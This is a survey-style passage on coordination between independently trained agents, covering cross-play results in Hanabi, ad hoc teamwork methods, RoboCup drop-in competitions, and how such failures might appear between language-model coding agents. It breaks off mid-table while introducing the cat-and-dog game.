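Agents trained by self-play settle on a or b and score 2. If half the runs settle on each, agents from different runs average 0 when paired, so they would do better choosing c, which always scores 1. A large entropy bonus keeps both agents close to random while they learn, and c has the best average score with a nearly random partner. In Forkel and colleagues' trials, the agents switched to c once the weight on the bonus passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

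The same averaging that causes relative overgeneralization helps here, because strangers cannot reliably reach the payoff of 2. Forkel and colleagues prove that in any game of this general type, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof assumes exact, continuous learning. They withdrew an earlier version that also covered learning from noisy samples, after finding a mistake.

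In Hanabi they used independent PPO with no special machinery:

| Players | Low bonus: self-play / cross-play | High bonus: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.66 / 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.55 / 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.73 / 23.59 |

The previous best cross-play score for two players was 24.30, and some deals make a perfect 25 impossible. Hanabi is therefore close to solved when the partners come from separate runs of one good method.

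The averaging still does harm when the best plan needs a dependable partner. Forkel and colleagues changed the cat-and-dog game so that removing the barrier takes 8 points off the score. Removing it still earns 2 points (10 − 8), compared with 1 for ending the game. But a bonus large enough to stop the private light codes also makes Bob so erratic that Alice can't rely on him to name a pet he can see, so she learns to end the game instead. In Yokai, a newer test game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents hardly learned to play.

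### Two implementations of the same rule

All these cross-play scores come from agents that one team trained using one codebase and at most a few different network designs. Two companies that agreed on "other-play" or "a high entropy bonus" would each write their own code and make hundreds of small choices differently.

Some of those choices affect how well agents coordinate. Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with different bonus weights worked together almost perfectly if both weights were high and close to each other. Networks without a memory of earlier turns needed a much higher weight than networks with one. The form of the bonus also matters. One common version rewards only the randomness of the current choice, while another also rewards an agent for reaching situations where it can be random later. For the second version, Forkel and colleagues constructed a game in which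 incompatible solutions remain however large the bonus is. Two designers who had agreed only to reward randomness could easily choose different versions.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, carried out the first systematic test. They built 22 implementations of other-play on top of independent PPO and trained each on the game Yokai with eight seeds, producing 176 policies. The implementations differed in features such as network type, number of layers, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and how heavily the agents discounted future rewards. Wolski and colleagues dropped the eleven implementations that failed to reach a self-play score of 5.

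Among the remaining 11, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. The first average has a 95% confidence interval of 4.61 to 5.17, so the test could have missed a small difference but not a large one.

This is encouraging, within limits. The same researchers wrote every version, so they tested only differences they had thought of, which did not include a misreading of the method's description. They tried one game, one coordination rule and one underlying learning method. In Hu and colleagues' older Hanabi experiments, other-play agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly, but cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated. That may be because larger networks can learn more elaborate codes, whether or not the partner's network is the same.

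### When the designers follow different rules

The larger assumption is that everyone uses the same rule in the first place. In the lever game this assumption can be quite weak. Suppose the partner follows other-play with probability *q* and otherwise comes from self-play, and so pulls one of the nine better levers, each equally likely. Then

value of the 0.9 lever = 0.9*q*

value of one of the others = (1 − *q*)/9

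The first is larger whenever *q*, the chance that the partner's designer has heard of other-play, is above 1/9.1, or about 11%. If *q* is zero, the 0.9 lever is the only one certain to fail.

Coordinating with unfamiliar partners is far harder in Hanabi. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) collected 128 agents from nine training methods and played every pairing 2,500 times, for about 41 million games. They call the average score with agents from other methods inter-algorithm cross-play. The last column below covers only partners from three methods that aren't designed for play with strangers.

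| Method | Self-play | Same method | Other methods | Partners not built for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| The same, with other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| The same, with Any-Play instead | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

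Agents trained with off-belief learning get the highest scores when paired with agents trained by the same method, but the lowest when paired with agents trained by other methods. Other-play raised same-method scores from 17.7 to 22.1 but did not improve scores with agents trained by other methods. A training method can therefore lead its own agents to a common policy without making that policy easier for other agents to work with.

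The choice of partners affects these figures. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 use SAD and the off-belief agents do not, so the others had more partners similar to themselves. That cannot fully explain the results, since SAD itself did poorly. *Off-Belief Learning* also reports much better results with other unfamiliar partners. Its level 4 agents scored 21.78 with the bot that favours colour hints and 16.76 with the bot trained on human games, compared with 4.05 and 8.55 for other-play. Off-belief agents take hints mostly at face value, which probably works when a partner's hints are informative but fails when they are codes.

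Lucas and Allen's own method, Any-Play, prepares an agent for variety. One agent in each training pair, the specializer, receives a random number at the start of every game and learns a different style of play for each number. The other, the accommodator, has to play well with all of them and work out from its partner's moves which number it drew. Both receive

reward = game score + λ log *q*

where *q* is the probability that the accommodator's network gives to the correct number and λ sets how much this matters. After training, Lucas and Allen keep only the accommodator.

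Any-Play had the best averages with outsiders but lost about 1.6 points in self-play. It is hard to know beforehand how much variety to train with. In the cat-and-dog game, Any-Play reliably found the barrier solution with four styles, which is also the number of actions Alice can take, but not with two, three, five or six. With partners not designed to play with strangers, Any-Play scored 7.4 points. This was the best result with those partners, but less than a third of what they score with copies of themselves.

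## Ad hoc teamwork, or adapting to an unknown teammate

Zero-shot coordination requires designers to agree on a way of training their agents. Ad hoc teamwork doesn't require that agreement, but it involves designing only one agent, which can usually adapt during the task. Stone and colleagues set out the challenge in 2010 for tasks to which every teammate can contribute. The teammates might be rescue robots sent by several countries after an earthquake, or old programs that nobody can easily change.

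Stone and colleagues also proposed a test. The tester picks a team known to reach some minimum score, replaces one random member with the new agent and records how the team does. After many teams and tasks, the agent with the highest total is the best ad hoc teammate. The minimum score excludes teams so weak that no newcomer could make them succeed. The ranking depends on which partners are in the pool, as do Lucas and Allen's scores for Hanabi agents from different methods.

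### Inferring the partner's type

The main method starts with a set of possible teammate types. Each type is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent assigns a probability to every type, updates these probabilities as it watches its teammate, and chooses the action with the best expected payoff. Bayes' theorem gives the update:

*P*(type | action) = *P*(action | type) × *P*(type) / *P*(action)

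Suppose Claude writes a series of functions and Codex writes the pages that use them. Claude considers two types of partner equally likely. One always expects a list, and the other expects a list 20% of the time and a dictionary otherwise. Codex's first page expects a list. The weights of the two types are now 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability of the first type rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%. The next page will expect a list with probability 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 87%. Under the first payoff table in the introduction, returning a list is then worth 8.7 and returning a dictionary 1.3.

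The same reasoning can correct relative overgeneralization. In the climbing game, agent 1 should play the risky action a only if its partner will play a with a probability above 61%, assuming that the partner otherwise chooses b and c equally often. Suppose a bold type plays a 90% of the time and a cautious type plays it 10% of the time. If both types are equally likely, the partner has only a 50% chance of playing a, so agent 1 should play c. After agent 1 sees its partner play a once, the probability that the partner is bold rises to 90%, the chance that it plays a again rises to 82%, and agent 1 should switch to a. If agent 1 had started with only a 10% probability that its partner was bold, it would need to see the partner play a twice before switching.

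### When the true partner is not in the set

Updating with Bayes' theorem can give badly wrong results if no type describes the partner exactly. Suppose the real Codex expects a list 95% of the time. Its first ten pages expect lists and the eleventh expects a dictionary. Under the "always a list" type, a dictionary had probability 0, so the type's own probability falls to 0 and can never recover. Claude now assigns probability 1 to the other type and switches to dictionaries, which will fail 95% of the time.

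Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, use a more forgiving update in their algorithm, PLASTIC:

loss = 1 − *P*(action | type)

new weight = (1 − η × loss) × old weight

The setting η is at most 0.5, so one wrong prediction can at worst halve a type's weight before the agent rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η at 0.5, the example becomes:

| What Claude has seen | Probability of "always a list" by Bayes' theorem | By the forgiving update |
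|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| One list | 83% | 63% |
| Two lists | 96% | 74% |
| Ten lists | Almost 100% | 99% |
| Ten lists, then a dictionary | 0% | 99% |

The forgiving update learns more slowly but recovers from the surprise. It still cannot add a type missing from the set. If Codex strictly alternated between lists and dictionaries, Claude could match it every time with a good model. But neither of Claude's two types describes alternation, and both updates would come to favour the second type. Claude would then return a dictionary every time and match half the pages.

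### Tests with other people's programs

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC on a pursuit game in which four predators surround a randomly moving prey on a grid. The teammates were programs written by students in a university course, who were assigned to write a team of predators and weren't told about ad hoc teamwork. PLASTIC took over one predator in each of 29 students' teams. Its only models of teammates were four simple types that the researchers had written by hand, none of which matched the students' programs.

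With PLASTIC in place of the student's own predator, the teams caught the prey 13.36 times in 500 moves, compared with 9.97 times with the original predator, even though PLASTIC had the wrong models. PLASTIC plans several moves ahead, and the students' teams evidently had a lot of room for improvement, so a highly tuned team might gain less from the same replacement or even do worse. PLASTIC also beat the original predator when it learned its types by watching the other 28 teams, and when it used types from one year's class with teams from another.

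A second test used simulated soccer, in which a few attackers try to score against defenders and a goalkeeper. The teammates were seven programs, most of them entrants in the 2013 RoboCup, an annual robotics competition. PLASTIC first learned a separate policy for each program from 100,000 practice episodes with it. It then joined one of the seven without being told which. In the version with a single teammate, it ranked the right program first 90% of the time after five attempts at scoring, and it soon scored about as often as an agent that had been told which program it was playing with.

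A simpler learner tried the seven policies in turn and counted goals. It needed about 1,750 attempts to match a single all-purpose policy, which scored 38.2% of the time, and about 10,000 to reach 41.8%. It learned only whether the team had scored on each attempt, whereas PLASTIC learned from every movement on the field. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners have a similar advantage over independent learners. But all seven programs were already in PLASTIC's set, so the soccer test measures only how well it works with partners it can recognise. Only the pursuit test includes new partners.

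An agent using PLASTIC has to observe what its teammates do, or at least where they go. *RecBayes* (2025) removes this requirement with a neural network that identifies the team and its task from the agent's own partial observations. That would suit an agent that sees only the files its partner eventually submits, although the method still tries to match the team to ones that are already known.

### Training with many kinds of partner

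A designer can train an agent with a varied population of partners, instead of listing types, and hope that it will also cope with new ones. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) explains that self-play in effect assumes a partner that is optimal or similar to the agent itself. In fictitious co-play, a well-known alternative, the designer runs self-play several times and saves copies of the agents at different stages. The final agent trains with all these copies, so it meets beginners and experts, and several conventions instead of one.

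Separate training runs may still produce similar behaviour. Other methods therefore reward partners for behaving differently from each other, or for working well with their own teammate and badly with other partners' teammates. The second approach can backfire, because partners may learn to sabotage the game whenever a teammate's moves look unfamiliar. The CoMeDi method tries to prevent this.

*JaxAHT* (2026) compares these methods after equal amounts of training. The researchers tried up to 140 settings for each method and task, chose the setting that worked best with one group of teammates, then tested it with others. The test teammates included hand-written programs, trained agents and imitations of human players. The tasks were two versions of a food-gathering game, two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, and a small version of Hanabi.

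No method was best on every task, but fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and ROTATE did best overall. ROTATE keeps generating partners that the current agent handles badly. Fictitious co-play did well even though its supposed weaknesses motivated many of the later methods. The researchers suspect that earlier comparisons controlled computing power less carefully. COLE was often the weakest method, and it did best with partners from ordinary independent training. Its own training partners had all learned only by seeking high scores, so they probably covered only the conventions that such training tends to find.

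They also tested whether an agent benefits from an extra network that summarises its teammate's behaviour. In the kitchens, where one cook might carry onions while the other delivers dishes, the better of two such designs did clearly better than an agent without one. The extra network made little difference in the food-gathering game and markedly lowered scores in the small Hanabi. An agent with a memory may learn to track its teammate without this help when the task requires it, in which case the extra training objective only hinders it.

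You and colleagues also vary the surroundings, because a partner that is easy to work with in one kitchen may be difficult in another. Their program repeatedly selects the partner and kitchen with which the agent currently scores worst. In five new kitchens, agents trained this way did better with a simulated human partner than agents trained with three other methods. However, selecting the worst pairings can only improve how an agent works with partners in the training population. The Any-Play results in Hanabi showed that an agent trained for variety can still do poorly with partners whose conventions its training didn't cover.

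### Robots from different universities

In most of these experiments, one research group made both the agent and its training partners. The RoboCup drop-in player competitions instead brought together robots built by different groups. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes the first three competitions, which involved 30 organisations and 510 minutes of play.

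All teams in this league use the same model of small humanoid robot, so they differ only in their software. In a normal match, five robots running one group's software play five running another's. In each drop-in match in 2014 and 2015, each of the ten robots came from a different group. The organisers announced the line-ups between half an hour and several hours beforehand and told the groups not to coordinate. Ordinary teams name a goalkeeper in advance, but the drop-in players had to divide the roles themselves.

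The robots could send each other messages in a standard format, giving their own position, the ball's position and the role they intended to play. Their scores combined match results with marks from human judges, who rewarded good passes and positioning and penalised robots for pushing teammates. The judges' marks were meant to credit teamwork by robots on losing teams.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
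| Groups in the final ranking | 6 | 23 | 27 |
| Matches | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Winner | B-Human | B-Human | HTWK |
| Drop-in rank of the main competition's champion | 1st | 9th | 9th |
| Correlation between drop-in and main ranks | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

In the two larger competitions, a group's success with its own robots only weakly predicted its success with unfamiliar teammates. Chance may explain part of this. Each robot was scheduled for only six to eight matches, and its results depended on four teammates. Organisers of a simulated league found that results became stable only after about half of all possible line-ups had played. Some robots also missed matches because they were not working. But HTWK, B-Human, Nao Devils and Berlin United finished in the top five in both 2014 and 2015, which suggests that the competition measured some lasting skill. All four had practised in smaller drop-in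 events in Germany.

A common message format did not make the messages dependable. Many robots misjudged their own position on the field and so reported wrong positions for the ball too. Of the 17 groups that described their strategy in 2014, eight did not accept everything their teammates sent. The following year the organisers barred robots that sent too few messages, but of the 19 groups that described how they used the information, seven still ignored all of it. B-Human's robot compared its teammates' reports of the ball with what it saw itself, and used a teammate's stated position and intention only after several reports had matched.

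Few groups described anything like inferring a teammate's type. Most robots followed a fixed rule, such as playing the ball when it was close and no teammate was going for it, and otherwise taking a supporting position. The robot that came fifth in 2015 used no messages and simply looked for the ball and kicked it. In 2014, some groups avoided the goalkeeper role because they expected the judges to give it fewer points, so the scoring gave robots on the same team slightly different goals.

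After each of the larger competitions, the top five robots formed a team and played the champion of the main competition. They lost 4–2 in 2014, a respectable result against a team that had conceded one goal in seven matches. In 2015 they lost 5–0. Several went for the ball at the same time, and none consistently stayed back to defend or forward to attack. Genter and colleagues suggest that the robots had been programmed for unreliable teammates and could not adjust to good ones. It was only one match, but the pattern resembles relative overgeneralization.

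### Pairing different learning rules

The robots' programs were finished before kick-off, but mismatches can also arise between agents that are still learning, if they learn by different rules. An earlier study had paired FMQ, a forerunner of the recursive FMQ method described above, with a weaker learner. FMQ led the pair to good results even in games where two copies of the weaker learner failed. Sullivan, Panait and colleagues (2005), in *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?*, showed that a good learner cannot always do this. FMQ failed in a simple extension of the game, and another high-quality method could not always compensate either. According to Wei and Luke's summary, FMQ and lenient learners easily reached the best equilibrium with their own kind but had difficulty when paired with entirely different algorithms.

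The climbing game shows how this can happen. Suppose agent 1 is an optimistic learner and agent 2 an ordinary one, and both begin by exploring at random. Agent 1 remembers the 11 it once received for a and keeps playing a. Agent 2 has average estimates of −6.33 for a, −7.67 for b and 3.67 for c, so it plays c, and the pair receives 0. Agent 2's estimate for c therefore falls towards 0, but it stays with c because 0 is still better than −6.33. Two optimistic learners would have earned 11, and even a pair that had settled on b would have earned 7.

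Agent 2 can escape if it keeps exploring. Each time it tries a, it now receives 11, and with a learning rate of 0.1, five such trials raise its estimate for a above 0. So whether the good learner can compensate depends partly on how long the other learner is set to explore.

### Teammates that adapt as well

Barrett and colleagues assume that teammates may react to an agent's latest move but do not learn from it over time. If a teammate does adapt, the best response to its present behaviour may not be the best choice. Suppose both agents in the climbing game play b and receive 7, and agent 2 always gives the best reply to the last action it saw. If agent 1 switches to a, both receive −30 for one round, which is 37 less than before. Agent 2 then switches to a, and both receive 11, a gain of 4 per round. The switch increases their total payoff if at least ten rounds remain after the first loss.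 If agent 2 needed to see a three times before reacting, recovering the losses would take 28 rounds, and if agent 2 never reacted, the losses would continue for as long as agent 1 kept playing a.

Stone and colleagues describe a related problem in which one agent knows the value of every option and its teammate learns only from the results it sees. The informed agent sometimes does best by choosing a worse option, because the result will teach its teammate something useful. To calculate when this is worthwhile, the agent must know how its teammate learns and how many rounds are left.

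If both agents adapt, they can also interfere with each other, as Claude and Codex did in the earlier example when both switched formats after every failure. An adaptive agent works best with a partner whose behavior stays the same, so two adaptive agents first have to settle which of them will adapt, which is again a problem of dividing roles.

Current research has made little progress on this case. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) observes that the teammates in most studies are still simple hand-written programs or trained agents that no longer learn. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) lists teammates that learn and adapt among the open problems. The closest recent experiment is in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), where up to three ad hoc agents and a human share chores in a simulated house. The agents combine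 general knowledge of the household with models of their teammates, which they learn from a small amount of data and revise as they work. But the agents apparently all have the same design, so the experiment provides little evidence about adaptive agents from different developers.

Language models have no explicit list of partner types, but they are trained on an enormous amount of other people's code and conversation, and they can adapt to a partner through in-context learning. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) describes its experiments as a test of whether such models have learned ad hoc teamwork without specific training for it. Its agents can discuss the task in ordinary language, which the methods above did not allow.

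Reading a partner's finished code can also be far quicker than inferring its type from its movements. But if Claude and Codex submit their work only at the end, neither can observe the other's work until the page has already broken. Adaptation can then help only if the team gets a second attempt.

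## Which of these failures could carry over to frontier models

The agents in the older experiments learned only the game they were trained on. A frontier model has already learned a lot about code, people and other AI systems before it starts a job, so it won't necessarily fail in the same ways. A failure should carry over only if its causes are still present.

### Four premises

The case for expecting trouble between agents such as Claude and Codex has four premises:

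1. The agents share a goal.
2. The good outcomes require their choices to match.
3. Their developers' training did not settle those choices in a compatible way.
4. The agents cannot repair a mismatch before it costs something.

If one of these is false for a task, the older results give no reason to expect a failure there.

Agents clearly share a goal when one team assigns both halves of a job, but less clearly when two programmers want different changes to the same code, such as sorting that ignores capitalization and an option to sort in descending order. Mediratta and colleagues built 155 pairs of such requests, where one program could satisfy both. Some pairs compete for the same lines of code, and others need a common interface. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that received both requests satisfied them in 62% of the competing pairs and 86% of the others. When it could also run the tests,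 its success rates rose to 98% and 100%, so nearly all the pairs had a joint solution that one model could find.

It can be hard to see that two agents' changes need to match. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes an agent that speeds up a price service by keeping temporary copies of prices, and changes the existing update function to clear them. At the same time, a second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, writing directly to the database without clearing the copies. Each change works alone, but after the merge the service still reports a price of 100 when the database holds the new price of 80.

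How often this happens in practice is unknown. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework. Only one of 834 runs produced combined code that failed a test it passed with each change alone. But people had already reviewed the original changes, which may have removed most conflicts from the sample. When the researchers changed functions that the other agent needed, 97% of runs failed.

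Public code settles many choices in advance because most programmers follow the same habits, but not the details of a particular project, where a model may still treat its own answer as the obvious one. Hayler and colleagues recorded Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 giving opposite meanings to the same light signal, and each called its choice the usual or natural one. A team can agree on such details if it notices them. On GitHub, Claude, Codex and Copilot share a memory as well as instructions.

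Agents that work in parallel may discover a mismatch only when somebody tests the combined code. The mismatch may take a few minutes to repair, or it may have much worse consequences. Payoff tables can show that a mismatch is likely, but somebody has to specify how serious it would be.

### What each failure predicts

| Failure | Cause | Condition | Counterpart in language models | Expected behaviour |
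|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Several equally good conventions | Each agent formed a firm preference separately | Habits from post-training or from work with copies of the same model | Confident clashes that recur with the same pair |
| Relative overgeneralization | Averaging over what partners might do | The best action needs an exact reply, and partners vary | One policy for a mixed pool of users, tools and agents | Excess caution, even with a partner that would have played its part |
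| Shadowed equilibrium | A one-sided departure from the best outcome is very costly | Agents give great weight to the worst result | Joint changes that do damage when half finished | Agents avoid ambitious joint plans or drop them after one failure |
| Moving target | The partner changes while the agent learns | Both keep adapting | Memory, context and new model releases | Agents switch conventions past each other, or old habits stop working |
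| Exploration noise | A trial action looks like a change of policy | The partner reacts strongly to single events | Random variation in a model's output | One odd reply ends a good arrangement |

If miscoordination is the cause, a given pair of agents with firm habits should almost always succeed on some details and almost always fail on others. In the earlier example, two agents with the same 90% habit matched 82% of the time and two with opposite habits only 18%, and firmer habits would widen the gap. Moderate error rates on every detail would point to a different cause, such as carelessness.

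For relative overgeneralization, the counterpart of a partner that explores at random is a varied set of partners. Consider the climbing game again, and suppose that 40% of agent 1's partners always play a, while the rest choose b and c equally often. Agent 1 must pick one action for all of them:

value of a = 0.4 × 11 + 0.3 × (−30) + 0.3 × 0 = −4.6

value of b = 0.4 × (−30) + 0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = −8.1

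value of c = 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

The best single answer is c. An agent that could recognise its partners would play a with the reliable ones and b with the others, averaging 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 6.5 = 8.3. Caution does the most harm with the best partners, who would have earned 11 with agent 1 but instead get 0.

Something like this happens in ordinary multi-agent training. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), methods that train one agent to respond to a whole population of partners tend to produce a fixed, all-purpose policy instead of one that adapts. Developers keep most of their post-training private, so it is uncertain whether frontier models had comparable training. A model trained mainly with copies of itself would have had very reliable partners and could have learned to be too bold. Predictions of clashes and caution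 therefore depend on different training histories, and one model could show both in different kinds of task.

Failures of simultaneous learning occur only when agents keep changing. A model's weights usually stay fixed during a job, but its context changes, so its behavior can change too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), for example, language-model agents choose names using a memory of their past rounds. The memory starts empty, so an agent's first choice reflects the model's own bias, but later choices can depend on what its partners did.

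New releases create the same problem over time. Hayler and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol took the safe option in the cat-and-dog game far less often than GPT-5.2. An agent or set of instructions tuned to the older model would therefore face a partner that behaves differently despite its similar name.

### When caution is a mistake

The same cautious action can be an error in one setting and the right choice in another, as two of the games from earlier sections show.

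| Game | Partners who can learn together | Strangers who meet once |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good conventions worth 2, a mismatch worth −2, a safe action worth 1 | Caution is an error, because they could get 2 | Caution is correct, because guessing averages 0 |
| Climbing game, with one best joint action worth 11 | Caution is an error, because they could get 11 | Caution is correct only if the partner is unlikely enough to play a |

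In the climbing game, both strangers can identify the best cell, so agent 1 should play *a* if it is more than 61% sure that its partner will too (the threshold calculated earlier).

Between a single meeting and a long partnership, the answer depends on how much time remains. Take the table in the introduction in which matching lists earn 5 and matching dictionaries earn 10. Codex currently expects lists. Claude can go along with this or try a dictionary, which earns 0 in the first round. With probability *q*, Codex follows in the next round and the pair earns 10 from then on. Otherwise Codex never changes, and Claude returns to lists after two wasted rounds. Over *T* rounds, compared with always using lists,

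gain if Codex adapts = 10(*T* − 1) − 5*T* = 5*T* − 10

loss if Codex does not adapt = 10

Trying the dictionary is worthwhile on average when *q*(5*T* − 10) > 10(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *T* > 2/*q*. If Codex has a 50% chance of adapting, Claude needs more than four rounds, and if the chance is 10%, it needs more than 20. Trying is never worthwhile on average if there is only one round.

Experiments with trained agents show the same trade-off. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains agents that test whether a partner can manage a better convention. With a partner fixed on the worst convention, they probed for three to six steps before giving in, while most other agents gave in within one to three, so they earned slightly less reward. With partners that could adapt, they earned more, because the other agents settled for the first convention that worked.

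Training with varied partners can also help agents coordinate with partners they didn't train with, although this variety is what causes relative overgeneralization. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* tested this in Hanabi by replacing 20% of the training partner's moves with random ones late in training. Scores with unfamiliar partners rose for all three learning methods. For one method, the average score rose from 7.70 to 11.38 with agents from other runs of the same method, and from 9.97 to 12.14 with agents from other methods.

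A language model's cautious choice is therefore weak evidence of relative overgeneralization. A better test would be to give the model good reason to expect its partner to choose the ambitious option, or enough rounds to find out whether it will, and then check whether the model still chooses the safe one.

### How alike models from different developers are

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models might have the same habits. In that case, premise 3 would often be false and clashes would be rare.

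The models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly, because two good models would agree on the right answers anyway. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from picking wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so the similarity could grow as models improve.

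Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

The evidence from open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' answers to prompts with no single correct answer. The average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%, measured by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same prompt will look alike on this measure. Even answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of about 70%. Some excess similarity remained after adjusting for this, but without comparable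 human answers, the paper considers it unproven that models are homogeneous.

Their own data still contain strong agreement on one topic. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Two answers drawn at random would both mention a river in about 65% of cases. Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried, so most subjects would produce less agreement.

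### Whether similar agents coordinate better

*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* measures how often an agent's new partner in Hanabi would make the same move as its training partner, in situations that arise during play. The researchers trained ten agents with each of three methods and ran 10,000 games for each of the 900 pairings. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

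This measure covers the moves that success depends on. Similar forecasting errors or metaphors are less direct evidence, because two models can be alike in most respects and still differ on the one detail that matters. For example, if two models agree on 95% of interface choices and a job involves 20 independent ones, they will agree on all 20 only 36% of the time.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested matching directly by asking 16 models to name things such as a city or a colour. The instructions were either to give any answer, to match an unseen partner or to differ from that partner. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

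| | Any answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Pairs of models that agreed more often when they had no reason to match also matched more often when they were trying to. So similarity does help, and the objection has merit. But different models still failed to match in almost half of their attempts. These questions allow far more answers than most programming choices do, so this failure rate may not carry over to code.

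*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) also found better matching within a model family. It points out that players with different ideas of what stands out may have no common focal point.

Clashes should therefore be rare where public text strongly favours one answer and more common over details specific to a project. Pairs of different models should do worse than pairs of copies when the agents must make the same choice, but better when they must take different roles, as they did when Ballestero and colleagues told the models to differ.

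### Models that read the rules

An independent learner avoids action a in the climbing game because it has tried a and received low payoffs. A language model can read the payoff table, find the payoff of 11 and infer that its partner can find it too. This should remove the form of relative overgeneralization that comes from trial and error.

There is some evidence that language models can avoid a coordination failure seen in standard methods that learn from repeated play. Hayler and colleagues gave language models a game whose best solution involves an unexpected action that a partner can understand only as a hint. The models reliably found this solution, while two of the standard methods, QMIX and MAPPO, did not.

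But an agent can't learn what its partner will do from the rules, so a model that is unsure may still choose c. Its caution would come from a belief about the partner, and better information about the partner should remove it. Real jobs also seldom come with a payoff table, so a model may have to guess how bad a mismatch would be.

Reading helps even less when several conventions are equally good, as with the nine best levers in the lever game.

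### Models that can talk

Premise 4 may not hold if the agents can talk to each other, since one sentence can settle a format before either writes any code. In the Django tests with deliberate changes, Xia and colleagues gave the second agent a short message describing what the first had changed, which rescued 82% of the runs.

Those messages were accurate and complete, and they described finished work. Agents working in parallel would instead have to describe plans that may still change. An agent also has little reason to announce a convention it regards as the natural one. The agent that kept copies of prices had no reason to warn about a bulk-update function that did not yet exist.

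If messages work as intended, they should prevent clashes over choices that at least one agent recognises as open. The remaining failures should come mostly from assumptions that neither agent stated and from messages that arrive late or that the partner ignores. Messages should also reduce excess caution if each agent believes the other's promise to do its part. If agents still choose the safe option after receiving such a promise, uncertainty about the partner's plan is a poor explanation for their caution.

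### Models that adapt during the task

Adaptation in context can end only a mismatch that the agents can see, so it should help most in long jobs with frequent contact.

Even then, both agents may adapt at once. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a repeated matching game in which language-model agents see each other's previous moves. Once they match, they tend to keep matching. Random first moves would match about half the time, so every trial in the paper starts with a mismatch. If both agents then copy the other's last move, they swap actions and remain mismatched, like Claude and Codex switching formats at the same time in the earlier example. Agents should therefore either match early or fail many times in a row, unless they differ in how they adapt or vary their choices at random.

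Other agents may adapt too little. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, report that language-model agents often keep following an outdated plan long after a partner has visibly changed strategy. They also distinguish between recognising the new strategy and acting on it, since an agent can estimate the strategy correctly and still choose an action that does not fit it.

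Agents can succeed at a task together without adapting to each other. In a reference game, one player describes an item so that the other can pick it out. People who play repeatedly shorten their descriptions and develop expressions particular to that partner. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) found that models succeeded without doing this. Their wording overlapped as much between players who had never played together as between partners. Agents that coordinate this way rely on vocabulary they already shared, and should do much worse on a task where their vocabularies differ.

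## Language models that must coordinate without talking

Models that cannot exchange messages can rely only on the task description and each other's actions. Hayler and colleagues tested how well models coordinate this way in small games, each built around one difficulty, such as dividing roles or choosing between equally good conventions. They explained cross-play in the prompts and instructed the models to aim for high cross-play scores, so the models had no reason to expect partners that shared their habits.

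### The Cat and Dog game

The main test is the cat-and-dog game from *Off-Belief Learning*, in which Alice sees the pet and Bob does not. These are its payoffs:

| Alice's choice | What Bob does | Payoff to both |
|---|---|---|
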